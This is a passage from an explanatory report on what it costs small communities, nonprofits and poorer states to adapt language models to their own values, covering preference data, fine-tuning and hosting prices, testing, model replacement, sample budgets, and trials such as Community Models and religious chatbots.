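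Freedman's system also leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes several answers, each member's reward model ranks them, and a vote decides which one the user sees. When members' views shift, the group can collect a few new comparisons and add new voters without repeating the expensive first step. But the vote can only choose among the answers the model has written, and writing several for every message adds to the running cost. Freedman tested the system on simulated annotators with sixteenth-, twentieth- and twenty-first-century values, so the experiment shows how the voting works but not whether it would satisfy a real congregation.

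Other methods learn about a whole group at once. According to *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), Group Preference Optimization trains a small separate model on many groups' answers to predict a new group's preferences from a handful of examples. Its first tests used survey questions. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method that needs no extra training and uses a few labeled examples to steer the internal activity of an existing model that judges answers. Both methods produce a judge, which the group must still use to select answers or label training data before users see any difference.

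### Disagreement inside a country

Many of these methods treat a country as having one set of values. Zhang and colleagues' survey suggests that this assumption fits everyday use poorly. People within each of the five countries differed widely, and the overall spread of preferences looked similar across countries.

Suppose 55% of people in one country prefer a religious reply to grief, and 45% do in another country of the same size. A single answer for both countries pleases half of the people. Giving each country the answer its majority prefers pleases 55%, a gain of five percentage points. A setting that each person or congregation could choose might satisfy nearly everyone.

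The choice of prompts affects this result. Inglehart and Welzel's scales come from questions on which countries differ a good deal, such as the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable, while Zhang and colleagues asked about wedding toasts and productivity tips. A national setting may therefore affect answers to direct moral questions more than it affects daily advice.

National averages also hide groups that cross borders or overlap. CultureLLM's Arabic model averages answers from Jordan and Iraq, and its Spanish model averages answers from Mexico and Argentina. *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way* (Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues, 2025) points out that people often belong to more than one culture. A Catholic of Korean descent in São Paulo might want different settings for questions about funerals and work.

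A reward model trained on everyone's data mostly reflects the majority, but it can still be a useful starting point. *PAFO* (2026) trains a copy of such a model further on the minority's comparisons. This suits a small community, which can use a large public dataset for general skills and spend its own budget on the points where it disagrees with the majority.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) proposes a single model that adjusts its answers to the user's group. The goal is that no available alternative would do much better on average within any group. The system has to know which group a user belongs to, and a good average can still hide poor results for a minority within the group.

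### Estimates for each kind of change

The amounts in the table are ones that researchers have tried, priced at the earlier rates.

| Change | Data | Approximate cost | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers closer to a country's average | None, only the country's name | Almost nothing | Ten survey questions, by Tao and colleagues |
| More self-expression in everyday answers | 10 sample answers in the prompt | $14 | 608 new prompts, by Zhang and colleagues |
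| Clearer opinions on surveyed topics | 50 survey answers and about 500 rewordings | $6 for the training | Mostly text classification, plus 65 open questions, by Li and colleagues |
| Set positions on about eight topics | 60–80 written answers | $3,000–4,000 | 40 questions, 34 of them unlike the training data, by Solaiman and Dennison |
| A prediction of one person's preferences | About 10 comparisons, plus a large shared dataset | $14 per person | Shenfeld and colleagues' work, as cited by Freedman |
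| A broad move towards traditional or survival values | About 5,000 choices, each among four varied answers | $7,000–21,000 | 608 new prompts, by Zhang and colleagues |

The last row matters most to a community whose values differ from a model's defaults. The 5,000 choices give about 15,000 training pairs. The lower price assumes one annotator per choice, and the higher price assumes three. Both prices may be too low for choices among four answers. An AI judge that agreed with the community's members would make the choices far more cheaply.

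Zhang and colleagues succeeded with 5,000 but didn't try smaller amounts, so the minimum may be lower. It is unlikely to be as low as a few hundred, since training on 230 human comparisons made one of Banerjee and colleagues' models worse. A group with money for only a few hundred judgements would do better to use them to check an AI judge, or to pay for 80 written answers instead.

Any of these projects also needs judgements for testing. Suppose a congregation sets aside 200 prompts and has three members compare the adapted model's answer with the original's on each. This would cost about $840 at the earlier prices. If the two models were equally good, the standard error of the win rate would be 3.5 percentage points, so 60% would be good evidence of a real change, while 53% could easily be chance.

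The estimates apply to single replies. Zhang and colleagues scored only the first turn of each conversation, and the PALMS and CultureLLM tests used standalone questions. None of these studies tested a model in a long conversation, where a grieving user might argue back or change the subject, or on tasks done on someone's behalf, such as arranging a funeral. The amount of data needed to change a model's behavior in those settings is unknown, so a community that plans to use a model in either one should run its own tests there.

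## What does an adapted model cost to train, run and keep current?

Once a group has its preference data, training an adapter on a small model can cost as little as $11. Staff time, hosting and the move to newer models cost far more. A group pays once for engineering, training, evaluation and safety testing, but has to repeat much of this work when it changes its base model. Maintenance and server rental are yearly costs, while providers of shared hosting charge for each use.

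### Training on 10,000 comparisons

Thinking Machines sells a training service called Tinker. According to its *Tinker Documentation*, the customer writes a short program on an ordinary computer, Tinker trains an adapter on Thinking Machines' processors, and the customer can download the adapter. In mid-November 2026, the company's *Models & Pricing* listed $0.44 per million training tokens for Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion weights, made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

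Suppose each prompt in the group's data is 100 tokens and each answer is 300. In Thinking Machines' *DPO and Preference Learning*, every comparison becomes two training items, one with the chosen answer and one with the rejected answer. Both include the prompt, so each comparison takes 800 tokens and 10,000 take 8 million. This estimate is generous, since 255 comparisons in a sample log from Thinking Machines' *DPO guide* total 112,638 tokens, or about 442 each.

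The bill covers more than 8 million tokens because DPO processes each item several times. According to Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions*, Tinker first calculates how probable the answers are, then processes them again to adjust the adapter. The company charges the training rate for both steps. The frozen copy of the starting model also has to score every answer. If that costs the same, one pass through the data uses 24 million billable tokens:

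cost = comparisons × tokens per comparison × 3 × passes × price per token

Thinking Machines advises one to three passes because DPO easily overfits, meaning the model learns the examples instead of a general preference. One pass on Qwen3-8B costs $10.56, and three cost $31.68.

Other companies charge about the same. Fireworks, a hosting company, would charge $24 for three passes on a model of this size, based on the rate in Morph's *Fireworks AI Pricing* (2026). An older price list in Together AI's *Model Shaping* implies about $29. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, estimates that for small models Tinker costs two to four times as much as renting processors directly. Renting directly would therefore save at most $24 on a $32 run, which is less than 15 minutes' pay for an engineer on $100 an hour.

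### Larger models

Thinking Machines also makes its own open-weight model, Inkling, which it released in July 2026. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company is focusing on customization instead of trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. The software developer Simon Willison notes that Inkling has a permissive license, Apache 2.0, and that the company doesn't consider it the strongest model available. The last phase of Inkling's training used data from other open models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Inkling may therefore have picked up some of those models' leanings, which a community should test for before adapting the model.

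The table uses Tinker's prices for the same 10,000 comparisons.

| Base model | Weights | Weights used per token | Price per million tokens | One pass | Three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | $0.44 | $11 | $32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | 17 billion | $1.50 | $36 | $108 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | $4.10 | $98 | $295 |
| Inkling | 975 billion | 41 billion | $5.61 | $135 | $404 |
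| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | $32.00 | $768 | $2,304 |

Inkling 2 Small costs less to train than Qwen3.8-27B even though it has 22 times as many weights. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and Thinking Machines prices such models by the number of weights used per token.

Even with Kimi K3.1 Pro, three passes cost about 5% of the $42,000 it would cost to have three people annotate each pair. But a group has to choose how far the model may drift from its starting version and how large each adjustment should be, and it rarely gets these settings right the first time. Five attempts would cost $540 with Inkling 2 Small and $11,520 with Kimi, so a group with little money should experiment on a small model first.

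An adapter is large enough to learn from the 10,000 comparisons. Thinking Machines suggests a rough rule for supervised fine-tuning that an adapter should have at least as many weights as there are tokens in the answers it learns from. The comparisons contain 6 million answer tokens, and an adapter of Tinker's default size for Qwen3-8B has roughly 90 million weights.

### Shared hosting

With shared hosting, many customers use the same processors and each pays for the tokens it uses. Tinker charges $0.30 per million tokens read and $1.00 per million written for Inkling 2 Small. Suppose a member sends 500 messages a year. For each message, the model reads 1,000 tokens, including the system prompt and earlier conversation, and writes 300. Each message then costs $0.0006, so serving a member costs $0.30 a year, far below the $5 in the earlier break-even example. Serving 4,000 members costs $1,200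 a year.

A stronger model can cost much more to run. At Tinker's prices, the same messages would cost $6.75 per member a year with Kimi K3.1 Pro, not counting reasoning tokens. Kimi always writes these before it answers, and the customer pays for them too. With 1,000 reasoning tokens per message, the yearly cost rises to $19.25, almost all of the $20 that a member in the earlier example would pay. Inkling 2 Small lets the customer turn reasoning off.

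Shared hosting isn't always available for adapters. Thinking Machines has a service specifically for this, but it is still in beta, covers only the Inkling family and has a waiting list for production use. Fireworks AI's price page lists shared hosting for fine-tuned models, but according to its help pages in July 2026, adapters needed a dedicated server. A group should ask its intended host whether shared hosting is available for adapters before training.

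### Renting a server or buying a computer

A dedicated server costs the same whether or not members use it, so it is a fixed cost. The usual unit is an H100, a data-center processor made by NVIDIA. Spheron's *Fireworks AI alternatives* lists rental prices of $2.01 to $2.69 an hour, or about $17,600 to $23,600 a year, for customers who install and run everything themselves. Wyse's *Together AI* gives $3.99 an hour, or about $35,000 a year, for a server that Together AI manages. According to Morph, running one H100 continuously at Fireworks costs about $5,040 a month, or $60,500 a year.

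Together AI charges for hosting by the minute, so a group can cut the bill by switching the server off when it isn't needed. Running it for four hours every evening would cost about $5,800 a year. That might suit a study group, but a grieving member who can't sleep would get no answer late at night.

Several groups can also split the cost of one server, as long as their adapters fit in its memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, of which Qwen3-8B takes about 16 and each adapter about 0.2. Ten congregations could share a server that costs $35,000 a year, each paying $3,500 and using its own adapter.

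This is much harder with a large model. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 1.4 terabytes and needs 18 H100s. Renting them at Together AI's rate would cost about $629,000 a year. For a small group, shared hosting is the only realistic way to run it.

A small model can also run on the group's own computer. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025) explains how to train an adapter in the cloud, download it, and run it with programs such as vLLM or Ollama. If a desktop with a good graphics card costs $3,000 and uses 400 watts for 12 hours a day, at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, the first year costs about $3,260. Local hosting also keeps members' messages about grief or marriage away from an outside company.

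The number of people a machine can serve at once depends on its speed:

users at once = tokens written per second × seconds between a user's messages ÷ tokens per reply

An active user who sends a message every two minutes and gets a 300-token reply needs an average of 2.5 tokens a second. At an assumed total of 2,000 tokens a second, an H100 running Qwen3-8B can serve 800 such users. The desktop, at an assumed 100 tokens a second, can serve 40. Messages tend to arrive in bursts, so it is safer to plan for half as many users. The last column below assumes that one member in 50 is online at the busiest time.

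| Hosting | First-year cost | Users at once | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, Inkling 2 Small | $0.30 per member | Set by the provider | Set by the provider |
| One rented H100, Qwen3-8B | $17,600–60,500 | 400 | 20,000 |
| Own desktop, Qwen3-8B | $3,260 | 20 | 1,000 |

The speeds are assumptions, so a group should measure its own machine before relying on them. But the cost differences are large. Even split among 20,000 members, a $35,000 server costs $1.75 each, almost six times as much as shared hosting of a larger model. Privacy and control are better reasons than saving money for a small group to choose its own machine.

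### Testing

The 200-prompt values test described earlier costs about $840, but a group also needs to check whether training damaged anything else. To test general ability, it can use a Thinking Machines script that runs published benchmarks through Inspect, a free testing program. Running 2,000 questions on Inkling 2 Small, with 500 tokens read and 500 written for each, would cost $1.30. The larger expense is an engineer's time to set up the tests and interpret the results.

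Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, so a group has to retest them each time it trains. For a model that consoles bereaved people, a staff member could write 100 messages from users who might be in danger, such as someone hinting at suicide, and check how the model replies before and after fine-tuning. Reading the 200 replies at six minutes each takes 20 hours, which costs $1,000 at $50 an hour. A bereavement counselor would probably notice more unsafe replies, but at a higher hourly rate.

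### When the base model changes

An adapter works only with its own base model, because training fits the added matrices to that model's weights. Hosts replace base models often. Thinking Machines withdrew 19 from Tinker on June 12, 2026, and another a month later. Llama 3.3 70B was in the first group, and Thinking Machines' *Model Deprecations* recommended two Alibaba models in its place. The company then scheduled one of them, Qwen3.6-27B, for retirement on October 23, little more than four months after it withdrew Llama 3.3 70B.

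Moving from an American model to a Chinese one may also change the values that the adapter has to counteract, since Negru and colleagues found that the two countries' models leaned in different directions. The amount of training that worked on Llama may therefore not work on Qwen.

A group that downloads its adapter can keep using it with the old base model on another server, but it may have to move quickly. Baseten, another hosting company, gives 30 days' notice before it withdraws a shared model, and customers can move to a dedicated server. OpenAI, which is ending its fine-tuning service, promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires less.

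Even without a deadline, an adapted model soon falls behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index of ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind by December 3 because 29 days had passed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

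If a congregation had chosen Kimi that day and spent six months on data and training, its model would have been about nine months behind the best closed ones at launch and 21 months behind after a year of use. Models that fit on a desktop start further back, with the best of them up to a year behind the leading models, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. As free chatbots improve, members may be willing to pay less for the congregation's model, even if it still gives the answers about faith that they want.

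Newer models are also much cheaper to run for the same level of ability. Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The fall is fastest for new abilities and slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall estimate of five- to tenfold a year. Roodman and Bye's benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, so the rate for advice on grief could differ.

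If prices fell 13-fold in a year, the $1,200 bill for shared hosting would drop to about $92. But the group would get most of that saving only by moving to a newer model, which requires training and testing a new adapter.

The group can reuse its prompts, instructions and test messages, and the human judgements it used to check its AI judge. The old comparisons are less useful. Thinking Machines warns that DPO can produce strange behavior when the answers in the data differ sharply from those the base model writes. It would be safer to have the new model write fresh answers and the AI judge compare them, which costs $270 for 9,000 pairs at three cents each. Two training runs on Inkling 2 Small cost $216, the value and safety tests cost $1,840, and 24 hours of an engineer's time costs $2,400, bringing the total to $4,726.

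Saving $1,108 on hosting doesn't justify spending $4,726 to switch models. Lower running costs would cover that expense within a year only if the group had about 17,000 members. A small group has better reasons to switch when its host withdraws the model or when members notice that free chatbots are more useful. Budgeting for one replacement a year seems sensible. Each replacement would cost more than $40,000 if people had to judge all 10,000 pairs again, so an AI judge that the members trust saves money every time the base model changes.

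### A first-year budget form

The example is for a congregation of 4,000 paying members that uses Inkling 2 Small on shared hosting. It takes the $4,500 data cost from the earlier plan, in which members check an AI judge, and assumes that an engineer earns $100 an hour and other staff earn $50. Staff time accounts for almost three quarters of the total, so skilled volunteers would save far more than a cheaper training service. The second year would cost about $11,900, because only the yearly and per-use costs recur.

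| Item | Kind | Calculation | Example | Own figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference data | One-off | Comparisons × price of each, plus checks on any AI judge | $4,500 | $ |
| Instructions, prompts and pilot | One-off | Staff hours × hourly pay (80 × $50) | $4,000 | $ |
| Engineering | One-off | Engineer's hours × hourly pay (80 × $100) | $8,000 | $ |
| Training | One-off | Runs × cost per run (5 × $108) | $540 | $ |
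| Test of values | One-off | Prompts × annotators × price per judgement | $840 | $ |
| Safety tests | One-off | Staff hours × hourly pay (20 × $50) | $1,000 | $ |
| Shared hosting | Per use | Members × messages × price per message (4,000 × 500 × $0.0006) | $1,200 | $ |
| Dedicated server or own computer, if used | Yearly | Hours × hourly rent, or purchase price plus electricity | $0 | $ |
| Maintenance | Yearly | Engineer's hours × hourly pay (60 × $100) | $6,000 | $ |
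| New base model | Yearly | Replacements × cost of fresh data, training, tests and staff (1 × $4,726) | $4,726 | $ |
| **Total** | | | **$30,806** | **$** |

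## Can small communities and nonprofits afford it?

If members did most of the work unpaid, a community of 5,000 people could run a model that follows its own written principles for about $8,000 in the first year, or a fine-tuned model for about $18,000. A small nonprofit that pays its staff would spend about $14,000 on the first option or $30,000 on the second. Many groups could raise that much. But in the best-documented trial so far, communities wrote their principles and then made little use of the models.

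### A constitution written by a thousand Americans

The trial followed a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways for the public to influence AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults, a sample representative by age, gender, income and region, helped write a constitution for a version of Claude.

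Participants voted on one another's statements on Polis, an online platform for collecting opinions from large groups. They had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. Moderators cut the participants' 1,127 statements to 275. The researchers selected those with the broadest support, merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions for an AI judge, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful".

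About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on the needs of disabled people. The team then trained two small Claude models that differed only in their constitutions. The models scored about the same on tests of mathematics and language, and people who chatted with both noticed little difference. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a test for stereotypes, but the two models had similar political leanings.

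These effects are small, and the researchers had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its constitution. They also trained both models on the same prompts, so some of the public's principles may rarely have applied. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post about the experiment, Anthropic says that using the same prompts was probably a mistake. It also reports that early versions of the models answered "hey" with an apology for harmful replies they had never given. The team doubted that it could have trained the models without close help from the method's inventors, and a congregation can't count on such help.

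### How Community Models works

The next project avoided that difficulty by leaving the model's weights alone. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* presents free software with which any group can write a constitution and chat with a model that follows it. Members propose principles and vote on each other's through Polis. The software sorts members into opinion groups according to how they vote, then scores each principle by multiplying the levels of support in the groups:

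score = share agreeing in group 1 × share agreeing in group 2 × …

Suppose a congregation splits into an older group with 60% of the members and a younger one with 40%. In the older group, 95% support the principle "suggest prayer to anyone who is grieving", as do 50% of the younger group. That makes 77% of the congregation, but the principle's score is the product of the two groups' support, 0.475, which is below the cut-off of 0.723 that Huang and colleagues used. "Suggest prayer if the user has mentioned faith" is supported by 88% of the older group and 86% of the younger, so it scores 0.76 and passes.

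The rule protects minorities, but it also favors vague principles, such as that a model should be respectful, because nearly everyone agrees with them. A fixed cut-off also becomes stricter as the number of groups grows. Two equally supportive groups each need 85% agreement to reach a cut-off of 0.723, while four groups each need 92%.

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording lasting disagreements in the constitution itself. If members still differ after an informed discussion, the document includes a main version and one or more minority versions, along with who supports each and why. The congregation could then make one version the default and let members switch to another. The paper also argues that a constitution needs regular revision, which makes writing it a recurring cost.

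For every message, the software has the model compare the question with the constitution's principles, then draft, check and revise its reply. If the model reads 2,500 tokens and writes 300 at each of these four steps, a message costs $0.0042 at the earlier prices for Inkling 2 Small, seven times the cost of a single reply from a fine-tuned model. A group could instead put the constitution in the system prompt and have the model answer once, which would cost about a quarter as much but leave out the check.

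### Three groups that finished

The Collective Intelligence Project describes three of the communities that tried the software. Sri Lankan journalists who cover technology policy wanted a model that was fluent in Sinhala, Tamil and English, explained AI policy through local examples, and followed Sri Lankan law on data protection. Nigerian social media influencers wanted their model to warn about privacy breaches, misinformation and cultural disrespect, and to recommend local solutions before outside ones.

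The third group, Second Life Project, supports people returning from long imprisonment. According to its entry in the *Community Model Library*, members lacked a safe place to ask questions, because the parole department's therapists can report what they hear to parole agents. Some had been in prison so long that they wanted to ask about pronouns and gender without offending anyone. The group asked Claude and ChatGPT what someone on life parole in San Francisco should do after a drunk-driving charge. Both gave the kind of standard advice members already got from the parole department. The group therefore wrote in its constitution that the model should always recommend contacting a lawyer before a parole officer.

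All three groups completed the process and got working models. The parole rule is good evidence for asking communities directly, since an outside panel might never have thought of it. Much of what the journalists wanted, though, was language skill and local knowledge, and a constitution that requires a model to write in Sinhala can't improve its Sinhala.

### Why members made little use of the models

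The people who wrote the constitutions often didn't use the resulting models much. The Collective Intelligence Project lists this among its main findings but gives no user numbers.

Its main explanation is that the groups had built personal chatbots. Anyone can tell an ordinary chatbot what they want, and the leading models adapt well to individual users. Most people also use AI alone, so a model made by their community appeals to them only if it is more useful than ChatGPT. The project found that members tended to start with broad values such as fairness before identifying anything that existing models did badly. It also concluded that it should have first worked out how the models would reach their users.

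The explanation fits the journalists and influencers well, since they work online. It fits Second Life less well because someone who has spent decades in prison may never have used a chatbot, let alone written a good prompt for one. Even so, a volunteer could put the rule about lawyers into a short prompt for everyone, without a vote or special software.

Low use doesn't prove that members were happy with the values of ordinary chatbots. The community models were on a separate website, and a person might prefer their answers but not enough to leave the app they use for everything else. No one has tested the same constitution inside the chatbots members already use, so the trial doesn't show whether members had little interest in different values or just didn't want to use another website.

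The trial is also weak evidence of how many groups want such models. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Model Library* lists 22 models, but they include a class experiment and two that imitate the film directors Werner Herzog and David Lynch.

### Schools, hospitals and courts

The Collective Intelligence Project now thinks its method suits institutions better than individuals. Its examples are a school district that provides AI tutors, a hospital that uses AI to help decide which patients to treat first, and a state court that adopts AI for its caseload. A patient can't get around a hospital's system by writing a better prompt, so they can influence it only through whoever sets its rules.

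The economics are also better because the institution already has users and a budget. If a hospital with 100,000 patients a year spent $50,000 on a constitution and its tests, the cost would be 50 cents a patient.

But the three groups in the trial wrote rules for themselves, while a hospital would have to let patients limit its decisions. Beltoft and colleagues say organizers should make clear whether they are asking people for their views or giving them binding power. A hospital also has medical and legal duties that no vote can override.

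So far, this remains a proposal. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that covers community governance of AI, finds that major AI companies have explored democratic methods but don't seem to have adopted them meaningfully. The Collective Intelligence Project itself has moved towards influencing labs and governments. Its *Democracy and AI* (2025) describes Global Dialogues, which surveys people around the world about AI, and Weval, which turns the public's wishes into tests for models.

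### Religious and civic models

Religious models are the best evidence that some people want a chatbot with a particular outlook. Faith groups have a reason to build them. When researchers tested 14 leading models, the models often left religious perspectives out of their answers to ethical dilemmas, according to Christianity Daily's *Study Finds AI Models Most Favor Agnosticism* (2026).

Magisterium AI, a Catholic chatbot from the company Longbeard, has up to 100,000 users a month by the company's count, according to The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025). It runs on GPT and Gemini models and draws on more than 32,000 Church documents. Forbes' *This Startup Is Building ChatGPT For Catholics* reports that its founder, Matthew Harvey Sanders, meant the chatbot for research, but that within three weeks users were asking it personal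 moral questions. Longbeard is now developing its own model, Ephrem, which it plans to launch in 2027.

Budgets for such projects are hard to find. PulseAugur's *Catholic AI chatbot startup Magisterium AI raises $3M* reports funding of $3 million, about 100 times the first-year budget estimated earlier for a congregation of 4,000. Longbeard has a far larger market to justify that amount. The chatbot's 100,000 users are about one in 14,000 of the world's roughly 1.4 billion Catholics. At that rate, a community of 5,000 would probably have no users, although regular recommendations from a priest would probably raise the rate.

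Ansari, a Muslim AI assistant, uses a cheaper approach. According to its project page, it relies on carefully written prompts and retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages and gives them to the model before it answers. MuslimMatters' *Faith and Algorithms* (2025) explains that the team added retrieval because early versions invented facts. Ansari now cites the Qur'an, collections of the Prophet's sayings and encyclopedias of Islamic law. People have used it in more than 20 languages, and many ask about religious law and balancing faith with worldly life.

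A reader's comment under that article suggests that this method can change a model's stance without any training. Amer Rizvi, a teacher, asked Ansari about a saying that Adam was 90 feet tall. Ansari answered that Muslims could not reject the saying and that gravity might once have been different. Rizvi wrote that ChatGPT would at least admit the story might not come from the Prophet, and he feared that answers like Ansari's would make Muslim students in Western schools doubt their faith. This is one person's test, but it shows that a model can follow a community's texts closely and still offend members who read them differently.

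The anthropologist Webb Keane raises a related objection in *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (Fauria, 2026). He argues that treating religion as a set of principles to extract distorts faiths whose followers don't see them that way. Keane is criticizing labs, but his objection also applies to a congregation's constitution. A list of principles may leave out the rituals and relationships that members turn to when someone dies.

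Even a single church can now build a customized AI. Christianity Daily's *California Pastor Creates 24/7 Digital AI Version of Himself* (2026) describes how Justin Lester, a Baptist pastor in Vallejo, made an AI double to advise members when he is unavailable. The church doesn't need a vote on what the double should recommend because it is based on the pastor's own views, but the congregation may not share all of his values.

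Civic groups seem more interested in shared tasks. Civis, which works on public feedback about policy in India, used Community Models to build a tool that evaluates draft policy documents. This tool is closer to the institutional uses the Collective Intelligence Project now recommends than to a personal chatbot.

### Money and skills at nonprofits

Many nonprofits that serve marginalized communities already depend on free or cheap AI for essential work, Phillip Olla writes in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. He expects companies to restrict free access over the next few years, which would force these nonprofits to give up the tools or pay for them with money they now spend on services. Companies may well restrict access, but Roodman and Bye found that the price of any given level of AI ability has been falling fast. A nonprofit content with what today's models can do will probably pay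 less for it each year.

Olla's point about privacy is harder to answer. An organization that handles case notes needs to separate its data from other customers', encrypt what it stores and keep records of how staff use the system. This costs more than an ordinary chatbot subscription. Privacy was one of Second Life's main concerns, since what members told a therapist could reach a parole agent. The Community Models software normally needs an Anthropic account, so members' messages go to an outside company. Running a small model on the group's own computer would avoid that, but its answers would be weaker.

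Technical skills are scarce too. The software is free, but according to its installation guide, collect-intel's *Open-Source Collective Constitutional AI (OSCCAI)* requires a database, a login service, file storage and several access keys. A web developer could set this up in a few days, but most counselors and parish secretaries could not. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, is an exception among community organizations because it has its own engineers.

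Many skilled people work outside companies, though. On Hugging Face's model-sharing site, models from independent developers rose from 17% of downloads before 2022 to 39% in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). Some of those developers might volunteer for a cause they believe in, but the figure doesn't show how many nonprofits have found such a volunteer.

Members may also need some preparation. Huang and colleagues accepted only people who had read about and discussed generative AI, because others had submitted off-topic statements in early tests. A community can't turn away its own members for being unfamiliar with AI. Raman argues in an MIT thesis, *Empowering Community-Driven Determination of Values for Language Models* (2024), that this unfamiliarity limits what people can contribute and that organizers should explain the technology first. A 20-minute introduction for 200 people would take another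 67 hours of their time.

### Two illustrative budgets

The budgets below are illustrations. They use the earlier prices for Inkling 2 Small on shared hosting, $100 an hour for an engineer and $50 for other staff. Each covers three options:

- a constitution that the model applies to every answer
- a small fine-tune, in which people judge 1,000 pairs of answers and an AI judge labels another 9,000
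- a fine-tune on 10,000 pairs bought from a vendor, with three annotators for each pair

All three include a move to a new base model during the year.

In the community of 5,000, unpaid members organize the project, judge answers and run the tests. Two hundred of them spend half an hour each on the constitution, and 1,000 members use the model and send 500 messages each.

| Community of 5,000 | Constitution alone | Small fine-tune | Bought dataset |
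|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's setup | $4,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Comparisons | $0 | $270 | $42,000 |
| Training | $0 | $540 | $540 |
| 500,000 messages | $2,100 | $300 | $300 |
| Maintenance | $2,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| New base model | $0 | $2,886 | $2,886 |
| **Cash** | **$8,100** | **$17,996** | **$59,726** |
| **Unpaid hours** | **295** | **383** | **195** |

The cash cost per member, spread over all 5,000, is $1.62 for the constitution, $3.60 for the small fine-tune and $11.95 for the bought dataset. At $15 an hour, the unpaid time is worth another $4,400 for the constitution and $5,700 for the small fine-tune. Finding people may be harder than raising the money, because the 80 hours of organizing probably fall on two or three members who are also needed for the congregation's other activities.

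The nonprofit spends $500,000 a year supporting bereaved people. Its staff organize the project, it pays for all judgements, and 1,000 clients send 100 messages each.

| Nonprofit spending $500,000 a year | Constitution alone | Small fine-tune | Bought dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizing and instructions | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Engineer's setup | $4,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Comparisons | $0 | $4,500 | $42,000 |
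| Training | $0 | $540 | $540 |
| Tests of values and safety | $1,840 | $1,840 | $1,840 |
| 100,000 messages | $420 | $60 | $60 |
| Maintenance | $2,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| New base model | $1,840 | $4,726 | $4,726 |
| **Cash** | **$14,100** | **$29,666** | **$67,166** |
| **Share of yearly spending** | **2.8%** | **5.9%** | **13.4%** |
| **Unpaid hours** | **25** | **0** | **0** |

The 25 unpaid hours come from 50 clients who each spend half an hour helping with the constitution. The small fine-tune costs as much as 15 weeks of a staff member's time at $50 an hour, so a bereavement charity would have to believe that the fine-tune would help clients more than 15 weeks of counseling would. The constitution costs as much as about seven weeks of staff time. The charity couldn't afford to buy a dataset unless a funder paid for it.

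Both budgets are based on people taking part online. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) puts the cost of an in-person deliberative poll, where a representative group meets to discuss an issue, at $1–2 million. The organization's own online pilot, with 1,200 people in 68 countries, cost between a hundredth and a tenth as much as traditional methods. A community that already meets every week could hold its discussions in person at almost no cost.

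### Is cost really the main barrier?

The trial of Community Models gives a strong reason to doubt that small communities and nonprofits can afford a custom model. The groups had free software and expert help, yet they made little use of what they built. If only 50 of the 5,000 members used the community's model, the cash cost per user would rise from about $8 to $122 for the constitution, and from $18 to $354 for the small fine-tune. Free comparisons would barely change these figures, since members already make most of the human judgements without pay. The break-even condition depends on how much more members value the model than a free chatbot with a good prompt, and the trial suggests that they often value it only slightly more.

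Magisterium AI and Ansari, however, found users, and *New Jesus avatar joins AI-powered religious app boom* (Rabey, 2026) describes a growing business in religious apps. These products may succeed because they give people something hard to get from a prompt, such as answers that cite sources they trust. Most also serve whole religions, so they need to attract only a tiny share of believers.

Cost may also affect demand. Community Models never retrained a model, so the groups may have received answers too similar to ChatGPT's to make a separate tool worth using. A better-funded adaptation might have kept more users. Testing this would mean giving some members of a community a fine-tuned model and others a model guided by a constitution, then comparing how many in each group were still using it after several months.

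For a group of several thousand with willing volunteers, low demand therefore looks like a bigger obstacle than cost. Cost still matters a great deal to anyone who needs a large set of human judgements, and to a congregation of 200, which would have to raise $30 a member just to set up and maintain the constitution.

A group can find out cheaply which obstacle it faces. The Collective Intelligence Project recommends starting with prompts that existing chatbots get wrong for the community and comparing answers side by side. If members prefer the adapted answers, 20 of them could paste the principles into the settings of the chatbots they already use. If most of them have switched the principles off a month later, the group will have found this out before paying an engineer.

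## Can poorer states afford it?

Most poorer states could afford to adapt a model's values. A country of 10 million people with five languages could do it for about $600,000 in the first year, half of it to run the model. But public programs in Latin America, India and Africa have spent their money mainly on computing and language, and haven't reported any deliberate change in their models' values.

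A government can train a national model from scratch, adapt an open-weight one, join a regional project, or buy a localized service, such as one from the OpenAI for Countries program. Training from scratch can cost hundreds of times as much as adapting an open-weight model or joining a regional project.

### A regional model for $550,000

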